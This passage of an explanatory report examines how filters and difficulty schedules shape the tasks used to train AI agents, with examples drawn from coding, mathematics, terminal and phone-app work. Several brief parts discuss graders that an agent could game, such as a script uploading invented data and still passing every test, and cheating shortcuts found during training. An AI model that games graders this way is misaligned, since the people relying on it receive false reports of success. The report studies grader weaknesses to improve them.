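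At 168 to 401 GPU-hours each, forty runs like those on SWE-Gym would take roughly 7,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours. The audit would add comparatively little. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it costs $1.30 or more per task, excluding the GPT agents' work. With a single reading and no alternative fixes, Claude alone agreed with the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT alone on 95%. Nobody has yet trained a model on tasks chosen by that cheaper check, or run the comparison on reconciliations and reports, where the grader is usually another model.

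## Which kinds of work the filters remove

The training comparisons on coding tasks can't show whether filtering removes whole kinds of work. They score each model on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks passed much the same checks as the training tasks, so work that those checks remove is missing from the benchmarks too.

In March, the accountant at the kitchenware wholesaler had to reconcile the bank account, persuade a supplier to wait for payment, estimate how much customers would never pay, and rework a sales report each time the manager changed the request. The accountant also spent Fridays moving the company to new accounting software, a job that will take until autumn. The reconciliation can become a training task after a few repairs, but the other four jobs are much harder to convert.

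Xu and colleagues call part of this difference "work openness", meaning how much an agent has to find out for itself because nobody specified the files, tools and rules beforehand. Work is bounded if its materials and rules are known at the start and it ends on delivery, and open-ended otherwise.

### Four selections

A job has to get through four selections to become a training task:

| The job survives if | What this tends to remove | In the accountant's month |
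|---|---|---|
| It left a result that someone can grade | Negotiation, persuasion, advice given in conversation | Talking the supplier into waiting |
| It fits in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the files and software | Work that depends on other people, live systems or long waits | Phoning the sales desk |
| An instruction can state it without ambiguity | Shifting requirements, many jobs with several good answers | The sales report, the estimate of unpaid debts |
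| A present model can finish it | Long projects, rare skills | The move to new software |

The supplier's email shows that the supplier agreed to wait until the end of April, but not whether a better negotiator would also have won a discount. A grader that accepts any agreement would reward giving away too much. The builder could have a model play the supplier, as Reflection did with simulated users in its tool-use tasks, but would then have to decide in advance what the supplier will accept. That makes the negotiation more like a search for a hidden number.

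With the sales report, the builder can keep the manager's last request and discard the earlier ones. The resulting task is clear, but it leaves out the hard part of the job, which was finding out what the manager wanted. Repairs that make an instruction more prescriptive also remove this kind of work, but less of it.

Filters can also remove tasks such as estimating unpaid debts, because careful accountants can reach different answers. One might say $7,000 and another $11,000, and a grader that accepts only the original figure will mark at least one of them wrong. Builders can keep these tasks if they pay for a better grader, one that uses a rubric to give credit for the reasoning.

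Filters that keep only tasks a model has completed are most likely to remove long ones. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task 12% of the time and a 40-step task 1.5% of the time. With only a few attempts per task, the agent will often fail every attempt at a long task it can sometimes complete, and the filter will remove that task.

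### How the losses compound

Take an invented pool of 500 bounded and 500 open-ended tasks, and suppose each selection keeps 80% of the bounded tasks and 50% of the open-ended ones:

| Selections passed | Bounded tasks | Open-ended tasks | Bounded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| One | 400 | 250 | 62% |
| Two | 320 | 125 | 72% |
| Three | 256 | 63 | 80% |
| Four | 205 | 31 | 87% |

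Each selection stage multiplies the ratio of bounded to open-ended tasks by 1.6 (0.8 / 0.5). A team that runs only one stage might reasonably think its effect on the mix is modest.

The table assumes that a task's chance of surviving one stage doesn't depend on whether it survives the others. In practice the failures overlap, since a job with no clear instruction is often hard to grade as well. If the same tasks failed every stage, the bounded share would be 62%. In real pipelines, the share is presumably between the table's figure and 62%.

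A difficulty filter with an upper limit on the solve rate can instead lower the share of bounded tasks, because the tasks that models always solve are probably mostly small and well defined. Suppose the fourth stage removes half of the bounded tasks for being too easy but only a fifth of the open-ended ones. The bounded share then drops from 80% back to 72%.

### A funnel for terminal tasks

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of filtering an actual task pool. Its method, RIVER, filters terminal tasks that Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated for *Tmax*, an open recipe for training terminal agents.

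| Stage | Environments left | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 14,399 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 reads the task and finds no fault | about 5,150 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 solves the task at least once in two attempts | about 3,500 | 24% |

The most common fault, found in 40.4% of the pool, was a grader that would pass work that didn't solve the task. To count as clean, a task needed a grader that recomputes the true answer or compares the submission with a correct one, rather than only checking the format or searching for keywords. This rule is a sensible defence against cheating, but it is far easier to meet when a task has one right answer. A test script could hardly meet it for a task that asks for a readable account of a server failure.

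Yao and colleagues' rules keep some harder work, because they count a hard but fair task as clean. They also allow tasks that can be done in several valid ways. They call a task ambiguous only if a necessary detail is missing, so that reasonable readings lead to different outputs and the grader accepts just one. But they count a task as defective if it needs a network connection or hardware missing from the container, so the filter removes work that the sandbox can't support.

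The labels are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 120 of the environments again without access to GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed that 94 of 105 rejected environments were defective, but that only 6 of 15 "clean" ones were clean. If about one rejection in ten is a mistake, the first stage removed nearly 1,000 usable environments. This estimate is rough because the sample took equal numbers from each kind of verdict rather than in proportion to its frequency in the pool.

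On the tests that Yao and colleagues used, models with 2 to 27 billion parameters improved more when trained on the 3,500 tasks that passed the filters than when trained on the full collection. The average gain was 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. However, the scores for the full collection come from Ivison and colleagues' own runs, which used a slightly different setup.

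But both tests and the pool consist of bounded terminal tasks. Ivison and colleagues generated the pool from a taxonomy, so it contained no supplier negotiations or six-month software projects for a filter to remove. RIVER's funnel shows how much a filter removes from work that is already fairly well suited to grading.

### Questions rewritten for the grader

For Beam, Reflection started from questions that real people had asked. Its graders for mathematics and science could check only a single short answer, so it dropped questions that asked for a proof, a written explanation or several separate answers. It also dropped questions that its grading model scored inconsistently. It removed web-search questions if the grading model's verdict on them looked subjective or if they depended on pages its search tool couldn't open.

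Science forums posed a bigger problem because people there often ask for an explanation, and nobody posts an official answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline in which a model rewrites such posts as short-answer questions and takes the reference answer from the replies. For instance, a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk becomes a question about its value.

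The original question asks for a derivation, while the rewritten version, on the same topic, accepts a formula that any physics student can look up or remember. This example might not have survived Reflection's own filter against guessable answers, which removes questions that a model can answer by reciting a memorised formula. A model may have to do the derivation to answer a harder question, but the grader still gives no credit for a clear derivation.

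The March reconciliation would lose even more as a short-answer task, which would require only the corrected balance, $214,605, and not the explanations or the correcting entries. A simple program could grade that answer perfectly, but the training would not reward a policy for writing an explanation that the manager could follow.

Rewriting a question is still better than dropping it, which would lose the topic as well. Beam's training also included office tasks that require reports, spreadsheets and presentations, not just short answers. Reflection trained a separate version of the model on writing, editing and open-ended conversation, using rubrics and reward models calibrated to people's judgments, and then combined the two versions. Another part of training can therefore cover some of what one filter removes.

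### What sourcing removes before any filter runs

A training set may underrepresent a kind of work because the filters removed it or because the builder never collected it. Separating the two causes requires measuring the mix of work in the world, in the candidate pool, and among the tasks that pass the filters. Sourcing accounts for the difference between the world and the pool, and filtering accounts for the difference between the pool and the tasks that pass.

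In Beam's final pool of mathematics and science questions, 65% were mathematics and 4% were biology. These percentages don't show whether biology lost more questions to the filters, possibly because its answers are more often words than numbers, or whether it was rare from the start.

SWE-bench Verified is also a "somewhat biased subset" of real coding, according to Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Epoch AI, 2025). About 87% of its tasks were bug fixes, 9% were feature requests and 4% involved reorganising existing code. Reviewers had estimated that an experienced engineer could finish 91% of the tasks within an hour and would need more than four hours for only three of them.

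Brand and Denain blame how the benchmark's builders selected tasks. Keeping only merged changes that also altered the tests favours small, isolated bugs, and human reviewers discarded some unclear problem statements that a programmer could have resolved with more context. This explanation is plausible because, as OpenAI points out, such merged changes often follow long discussions between maintainers and contributors, and a change that took weeks of discussion is less likely than a five-line fix to have a self-contained description.

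However, Brand and Denain don't compare the discarded tasks with the kept ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. Another imbalance comes from sourcing, because the builders drew on only twelve projects, and one of them, the web framework Django, supplied nearly half of the tasks.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, looked at a much wider range of work. They used a model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Most benchmark tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Other fields that people mostly work in on computers were nearly absent:

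| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

The tasks also concentrated on getting information and working with computers, and rarely involved other people. Wang and colleagues suspect that builders prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. If so, the first and third selections happen when people decide what to collect, before any candidate task exists.

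Their data describe finished benchmarks, so they show the combined effect of sourcing and filtering. These benchmarks are tests, not training sets, though the two often come from similar sources. The 220 *GDPval* tasks in the study touch 48% of O*NET's job families, while SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks touch 13%. The gap suggests how much the starting point matters, since Patwardhan and colleagues built *GDPval* from a list of occupations, whereas SWE-bench started from code changes. *GDPval* is broader even though it excludes work that relies on tacit knowledge or on talking to people.

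A single task is enough for a benchmark to "touch" a job family, so a benchmark could touch management with one scheduling problem and leave out nearly everything managers do.

When nearly all the candidate tasks are bounded, filtering changes the overall mix very little, so a builder who looked only at the overall percentages would hardly notice the loss of open-ended tasks. If 950 of 1,000 candidates are bounded, three stages with the invented survival rates raise the bounded share from 95% to just under 99%, but leave only about six of the 50 open-ended tasks.

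### Work that stays in the task but not in the score

A task can also pass the filters while part of its work no longer counts toward the grade. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) compares the deliverables a task requires with what its grader checks. It examines all 25 public integration tasks from the coding benchmark APEX-SWE, in which an agent connects several software services. In 13 of them, a deliverable could contain altered data and still pass every test.

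In one task, the agent must write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list. An agent could upload invented users and pass. When Hua and colleagues added a single check on the contents, three altered scripts failed it after passing all six original tests.

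They treat this as a gap in grading because the task itself asks for the data. Other omissions only limit what the score means. For example, a *GDPval* task about managing a grant doesn't include getting the final document signed off and archived, which happens later in the same workflow. A good score is still valid evidence that a model can do the drafting, but not that it can manage grants.

This distinction is also useful for training tasks. The March rubric gives no points for leaving a workbook that next month's accountant can continue from, although a real accountant's colleagues would complain about a messy one. The task would still count as accounting in any tally of occupations, so surveys of coverage miss this kind of loss.

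### How far training carries over

This would matter little if training on bounded work made models better at everything else, and Beam offers some encouraging evidence. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the way through reinforcement learning, although the run had included no search or browsing tasks up to that point. For about half of that stretch, Reflection trained the model only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and then for a while only on software engineering.

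The rise is large enough to take seriously, but there are three reasons for caution. Before reinforcement learning began, Reflection had briefly trained the model on demonstrations from all its domains, so searching wasn't new to it. No parallel run included search tasks, and such a run might have gained much more. And during the phase without software engineering, scores on software tests only held steady, so transfer wasn't equally strong everywhere.

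Yao and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They sorted RIVER's surviving environments into eight skill groups and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only two of them, debugging and systems. Working back from their published percentages gives these results on held-out tasks:

| Training | Debugging and systems (130 tasks) | The six other groups (232 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32% | 32% |
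| On two groups | 48% | 50% |
| On all eight groups | 53% | 54% |

Training on two groups helped with the other six as much as with those two. Training on all eight did slightly better, but the difference on the other six was only 11 tasks, which could be due to chance. The eight-group run also had about four times as many environments, so any real advantage may have come from quantity rather than variety.

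Yao and colleagues think this happens because reinforcement learning mostly teaches general habits, such as checking a result before finishing, and changes specific skills little. In their data, an agent's habits predicted success better than the skills it used, scoring 0.74 against about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a habit can predict success without causing it. When they rewarded the agent for checking its work, it checked more often but did no better overall.

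If they are right, a builder could leave out many topics with little loss, provided the model already has the skills. The same explanation is a reason to worry about leaving out open-ended work, which needs different habits. An agent given a fully specified task and nobody to talk to has no reason to ask a question, propose two options or say that the request no longer makes sense. Training on such tasks might even discourage those habits, since they take time and earn no reward.

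Neither experiment tests this. BrowseComp has short, checkable answers, and all eight of RIVER's groups consist of terminal tasks with automatic graders. Together, the two experiments are decent evidence that training transfers from one kind of bounded work to another.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Coding lets researchers compare a narrow grader with the judgment of the people who would use the work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers to review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

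Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

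Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. The study also concerns graders more than the choice of tasks. It shows that the tests miss things maintainers care about, but it doesn't show that training on test-graded tasks caused the agents' shortcomings or that adding open-ended tasks would fix them.

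Newer benchmarks try to grade what maintainers want. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks, each the product of about 40 hours of work, that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped to build. A solution fails if it misses any criterion that a maintainer would block the change over. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric covering correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, clean style and the project's conventions. Cognition, which sells coding agents, says the benchmark accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro.

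Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, reports a best score of 49.1% on it, by Claude Fable 5.2. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, which grades with tests alone, the best system solves 99.4% of tasks. Much of that gap must come from task difficulty, since Cognition looked for hard tasks. But it does mean that systems can score almost perfectly on test-graded tasks and still produce many changes that fall short of a maintainer's standard.

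### Keeping open-ended work in the pool

The easiest remedy is to report survival by category. Suppose a builder converts 200 reconciliations and 200 cash forecasts, and 120 and 25 of them survive. Reporting only that 145 of 400 tasks passed would hide the gap between a 60% survival rate for reconciliations and 12.5% for forecasts. Yao and colleagues do this well for RIVER, charting for each of nine task categories and eight skill groups how many environments the fault check rejected, how many GPT-5.4 couldn't solve and how many remained. A category that loses most of its tasks to the fault check needs better graders, whereas one that loses them because the solver fails may only need more attempts or a stronger model.

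Builders can also set separate difficulty limits for each category. If a model typically passes 50% of its attempts at reconciliations and 8% at forecasts, a single minimum pass rate of 20% removes nearly all the forecasts. A lower minimum for forecasts, with an expert to certify the ones no model solves, would keep many of them. In the invented pool of 1,000 tasks, raising the survival rate of open-ended tasks from 50% to 80% at one of the three stages leaves 100 of them instead of 63, and the share of bounded tasks among those kept falls from 80% to 72%.

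Graders should meet the same standard in every category of work. Accepting weak graders for forecasts because good ones are scarce would fill the pool with tasks that reward bad forecasts.

Reweighting keeps the same pool of tasks but changes how often each one is used in training. To get an even mix from 256 bounded and 63 open-ended tasks, each open-ended task would have to be used about four times as often as each bounded one. This repetition makes memorisation more likely and increases the effect of any faulty tasks. If 5% of the bounded tasks and 20% of the open-ended ones are faulty, reweighting raises the share of training spent on faulty tasks from about 8% to 12.5%. The forecasting tasks that survive the filters are also likely to be the most predictable ones, and reweighting can't restore a category that the filters have removed entirely.

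Reflection balanced Beam's coding tasks across programming languages and projects. It gave each terminal task up to 460 labels, covering its subject, properties such as the kind of deliverable, and the style of the instruction, and used these labels to remove near-duplicates. Competition problems dominate the public mathematics collections, so Reflection widened the range of topics by generating questions from an invented university curriculum covering 38 course areas. Each question still had to have a single numerical or closed-form answer, which excluded proofs.

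Restoring the formats that filters remove, as well as the topics, requires better graders, which are expensive. Each FrontierCode task takes 40 hours of work, which would cost more than builders usually pay for a training task. Few builders could afford that for a whole collection, but many could afford it for the categories that lose the most tasks.

To help measure the damage from filtering, the builder could also set aside 50 rejected jobs, such as the estimate of unpaid debts or the changing sales report, and never train on them. After training, experienced accountants would compare the old and new models' work on these jobs without knowing which model produced which. Fifty jobs are too few to detect a small change, but they would be enough to show if the model had become much better at reconciliations and worse at related work.

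## How filtering shapes difficulty during training

Pass rates measured before training become outdated as the model changes. Some builders measure once and train on a fixed set of tasks, while others keep measuring and add or remove tasks as the model improves. Filtering once is simpler and may be good enough for a short run. For long runs, the evidence favours adjusting the set during training, though most of it comes from mathematics, puzzles and phone apps, not office work.

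### One task, several pass rates

A task's difficulty, as measured by its pass rate, depends on the task, the policy attempting it, and the budget, meaning the tokens, steps or minutes that each attempt may use.

*MagicBeanStalk*, a project that generates mathematics problems for training, varied the model and the budget separately. For the first test, it took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano, a small model, had failed at least once in eight attempts, and gave them to gpt-oss-120b with the same budget of 32,000 tokens. Changing only the model moved 32.3% of the problems to a different category (never, sometimes or always solved).

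Some of that movement is chance. If GPT-5-nano solves a problem 95% of the time, the problem is in this set only because an attempt happened to fail, and all eight attempts in a second round would succeed 66% of the time. The researchers also had gpt-oss-120b retry about 1,250 problems that it had failed all eight times. With the model and the limit unchanged, it solved 9.5% of them at least once.

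Raising the token budget from 16,000 to 64,000 cut the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved by about two-thirds, so most of the problems that seemed unsolvable at the lower budget only needed more tokens.

In the March task, too, a policy that needs forty tool calls to check every line of the bank statement will fail every time if the limit is thirty, however good its accounting is. In competitive programming, a time limit that suits C++ can make a problem impossible in Python, which runs more slowly. Reflection therefore allowed Python on only 70% of Beam's programming problems, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Beam's training also deliberately varied the token budget through a "reasoning effort" setting, so each task had a different pass rate at each setting.

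A fixed budget can become tighter during a run as the agent's responses get longer. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average response grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens, mostly because the agent took more steps. A limit that is high enough at the start may therefore cut off good attempts later.

### How a one-time filter ages

Suppose the builder has repaired the March task, and training raises the policy's pass rate on it from 2% to 30% and then to 90%. The filter keeps a task if eight attempts include at least one pass and one failure, and each group of eight costs $60, as before:

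| True pass rate | Chance that the filter would keep the task | Cost per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | $400 |
| 30% | 94% | $64 |
| 90% | 57% | $105 |

A filter that runs once, before training, tests the task when its pass rate is 2% and will probably drop it. The task would then be missing from the pool later in training, when the policy could learn from it in 94% of groups.

If the task gets through the filter by luck, or because the builder screened with a stronger model, it causes the opposite problem later. At a pass rate of 90%, the policy passes all eight attempts in 43% of groups and learns nothing from those groups. At 98%, this happens in 85% of groups, and training keeps running attempts on a task the policy has already learned.

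Du and colleagues tracked how often all attempts in a group earned the same reward, using a fixed pool of 2,699 coding tasks. With the OpenHands coding agent, the share of such groups rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the pool to 51.4% in the third. Between the first and last third of the run, groups in which every attempt failed fell from 16.8% to 12.1%, while groups in which every attempt passed rose from 28.3% to 39.4%. Tasks became too easy to be useful more than twice as fast as hard tasks became useful. With another agent, OpenCode, the two changes nearly cancelled out, and the share of equal-reward groups stayed at about 43%.

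These figures come from single runs, and no parallel run used a refreshed pool. They show that a fixed pool can age, but not how much refreshing it would have helped. The ageing was also fairly slow, since nearly half of the groups were still mixed in the third pass.

Beam's pool changed much more over its far longer run. The model reliably solved about 10% of the competitive programming problems at the start and about 70% by the end. The web-search questions that Reflection generated with a method called InfoSeek were useful early in development, but most were too easy by the end of Beam's training. The Beam report includes no control run either.

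Public collections can already be too easy for a model before training starts. *MagicBeanStalk* pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems, mostly from widely used training sets. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b solved more than 80% of them on every attempt, 12.2% on only some attempts, and 6.3% on none.

### Why a narrow band wears out together

Tasks that are equally hard for the policy today, such as those with pass rates near 50% that a strict filter keeps, will probably become easy at about the same time.

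A simple model shows the effect. The odds of success are the ratio of passes to failures, so a pass rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, 90% means 9 to 1, and 98% means 49 to 1. Suppose training multiplies the odds on every task by the same amount. The table compares a pool in which every task starts at 50% with one in which a third of the tasks start at 2%, a third at 10% and a third at 50%:

| Progress of the policy | Mixed groups, narrow pool | Mixed groups, spread pool |
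|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 99% | 57% |
| Odds multiplied by 9 | 57% | 77% |
| Odds multiplied by 49 | 15% | 63% |

The narrow pool is much better at first but nearly useless by the end. The spread pool wastes 43% of its groups at the start, but its hardest tasks reach a pass rate of 50% when its easiest reach 98%. The narrow pool is the better choice for a team that can only afford a short run. The model may overstate how well the spread pool does, because a policy may improve more slowly on tasks where it rarely succeeds.

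*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) tested this with generated puzzles whose difficulty could be set exactly. In one, the policy has to sort a list that gets longer with each level. When the policy trained on only the two easiest levels, the share of useful groups eventually fell to zero. When the puzzles were drawn evenly from levels 0 to 100, some groups were always useful, but never many.

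The paper's own method starts at level 0 and adds the next level once the policy solves 90% of the puzzles at the current top level. It also drops the lowest levels as training proceeds. This method kept the share of useful groups higher than any fixed range of levels did, and the policy learned faster. The comparison is controlled, since only the choice of levels differed.

They then trained on 256 kinds of puzzle at once. After 400 steps, the policy had reached level 12 on some kinds and was still at level 0 on others. For all four models they tried, training on a fixed spread of levels from 0 to 20 gave worse results on new kinds of puzzle than adjusting the difficulty during training. So a wide spread does not replace adjustment, and each kind of work may need its own schedule, since a policy could master bank reconciliations while still failing most cash forecasts.

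The evidence for training on a spread of difficulties is weaker in coding. Training on one half of Du and colleagues' screened difficulty range worked as well as training on the whole range, although single runs could have missed a modest benefit from the wider range. Practitioners still seem to want variety. A researcher at a smaller AI lab told Barber and Denain that a training environment needs a "smooth gradient" of difficulty.

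### Retiring tasks and bringing them back

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, a group of eight attempts still contains both passes and failures 94% of the time, the same as at 30%. The chance of a mixed group stays above half until the pass rate reaches about 92%. Retiring a task at 70% therefore makes sense only if the builder has harder tasks that would teach the policy more, and a builder with few tasks should keep using it.

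A retirement rule also needs to account for noise. If a task's true pass rate is 50%, a group of eight attempts will have six or more passes about 14% of the time. A rule that retires tasks after a single such group would remove more than half of these tasks within five visits. Requiring six or more passes on two visits in a row cuts the chance of wrongly retiring a task on any given pair of visits to about 2%.

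Retired tasks should stay available, because a policy can get worse at tasks it no longer trains on. In Du and colleagues' run with a third agent, Claude Code, the observed solve rate rose on 1,135 tasks and fell on 471. The median fall was one attempt in eight, so many of the falls could be due to chance, but occasionally retesting retired tasks would catch the real ones.

Never-solved tasks can go into a reserve in the same way, provided someone has shown that they are valid. *MagicBeanStalk* gives an idea of how many might later return to training. It had gpt-oss-120b retry 1,250 problems, and training on new problems derived from them raised the share the model solved at least once from 9.5% to 25.0%. The 25.0% figure alone would overstate the effect of training, because the model would probably have solved more than a third of those problems without it.

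The builder doesn't have to test the whole reserve on a fixed timetable. They can hold back the year-long reconciliation until the policy passes the single-quarter version about a third of the time, then run a group of eight attempts on it. Shortcuts remain a risk with such tasks. Reflection reviewed Beam's attempts after every round of experiments and removed tasks where it saw new ways of cheating. If a task's pass rate jumps from zero to 90% between two tests, the builder has good reason to check the attempts for shortcuts.

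### Weighting instead of dropping

A softer approach keeps every task but samples some more often. Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an early example. During training, Moonshot tracked the model's latest pass rate on each problem and sampled problems in proportion to one minus that rate. The March task would get a weight of 0.98 at a pass rate of 2%, 0.70 at 30% and 0.10 at 90%.

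Kimi's rule phases out mastered tasks without a cutoff, but it handles never-solved tasks badly because it gives them the largest weight. In Du and colleagues' unscreened coding pool, choosing tasks at random would send 72.7% of visits to never-solved tasks. Kimi's rule would raise that to about 91%, if the sometimes-solved tasks had an average pass rate of 50%.

In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kong, Guo and colleagues compared Kimi's rule with others by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems. Choosing problems at random gave an average score of 44.09%, and Kimi's rule added 0.57 points, which could easily be noise.

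They blame part of this on the use of a single recent pass rate, which varies a lot from one visit to the next. Eight attempts at a problem with a true pass rate of 50% give an estimate with a standard error of about 18 points. Their method averages each problem's results over all past visits, adjusted for how well the policy should have done at the time. It then fills half of each batch with problems slightly above the policy's present level and half with problems slightly below it. This method scored 45.89%, 1.8 points more than choosing problems at random. The gain is modest and covers one kind of work, but the averaging requires nothing extra and would suit any pool that the policy visits repeatedly.

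### Making tasks harder on demand

Retirement and weighting eventually run out of material because they only rearrange the tasks the builder already has. Beam's developers changed the mix of tasks five times and, 83% of the way through the run, added a new, harder set of software tasks. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the model's success rate at the same effort setting rose from 35% shortly before the addition to 41% at the end of the run. The harder tasks may have helped, but the model was already improving before they arrived, and no comparison run continued without them.

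Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2World*, made the comparison that the Beam run lacks. They built working copies of phone apps from recordings of people using them, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to operate the copies. After a first stage on 1,280 tasks, they continued from the same model in four different ways, each for 20 more rounds of training. MobileGym is an outside benchmark, and the scores are average success rates in percent over three runs:

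| Tasks in the second stage | Researchers' own benchmark | MobileGym |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, guided by the current policy's results | 61.1 | 25.2 |
| New tasks from the same generator, without those results | 56.9 | 22.2 |
| First-stage tasks with new names and values | 55.3 | 21.0 |
| First-stage tasks drawn again | 52.2 | 19.7 |

Only the difference between the top two rows isolates the effect of feedback. The other two versions also allowed 30 steps per attempt instead of 45, so budget and difficulty changed together. On MobileGym, feedback added 3.0 points, with a rough 95% interval from just above zero to about six.

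Under this guidance, the current policy made four attempts at each candidate task, and a stronger outside model checked whether the task was solvable. If the outside model succeeded and the policy's average reward was above 0.8, the system made the task harder, at most twice. It never simplified a hard task. Over two rounds, 122 of 853 valid candidates were easy enough to qualify, and the changes turned 73 of them into usable training tasks. Most of the benefit came from proposing better tasks in the first place. About 76% of the guided tasks produced varied rewards, compared with 46% of the unguided ones.

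Feedback also changed what the tasks involved. Between the two rounds, the share of selected tasks that spanned several screens, returned to an earlier one or required recovery from a problem rose from 46% to 71%, so better pass rates alone can't explain the gain. Extra mixed groups from familiar tasks were a poor substitute for new tasks. When Wang and colleagues kept redrawing first-stage tasks until that version had trained on as many useful groups as the guided one, it still reached only 54.3% on their benchmark.

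Hardening a task made from real work takes more care. The builder could add a second bank account to the March task, with a transfer between accounts that appears in March on one statement and in April on the other. Accountants face this difficulty in real work. Requiring an unusual worksheet name would also lower the pass rate, but it would teach nothing about accounting. Nobody has done either new version of the job, so each needs a new reference solution and another round of checks. Automatic checks can make mistakes here as well. In *Trace2World*, people could solve 36 of 400 tasks that the outside model had rejected.

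### The cost of measuring again

Measuring the pass rate of tasks in active use takes almost no extra compute, because every training group already provides an estimate. The extra compute goes to measuring tasks not currently used in training and to generating groups that are then discarded. In Kong and colleagues' comparison, discarding uniform groups at every step took 2.33 times as long as choosing problems based on their past results.

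Rechecks take a lot of running time when attempts are long. An attempt in Du and colleagues' system took 920 seconds on average, so eight new attempts at each of their 2,699 tasks would take about 5,500 hours, as much as a whole pass of training. Eight attempts at each of 50 tasks chosen at random from the reserve would take about 100 hours. If a tenth of the reserve had become learnable, the sample would almost certainly include some of those tasks. The builder could then test the remaining tasks in the categories where successes appeared.

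A schedule can only select tasks that have a grader and are in the pool or the reserve. The generator in *Trace2World* rejects any task that depends on app behaviour missing from its recordings, even if the task would be useful for training. In the accountant's month, the year-long reconciliation can return from the reserve once the policy has improved enough. The negotiation with the supplier never became a task, so it has no pass rate to re-measure, however much the policy improves.
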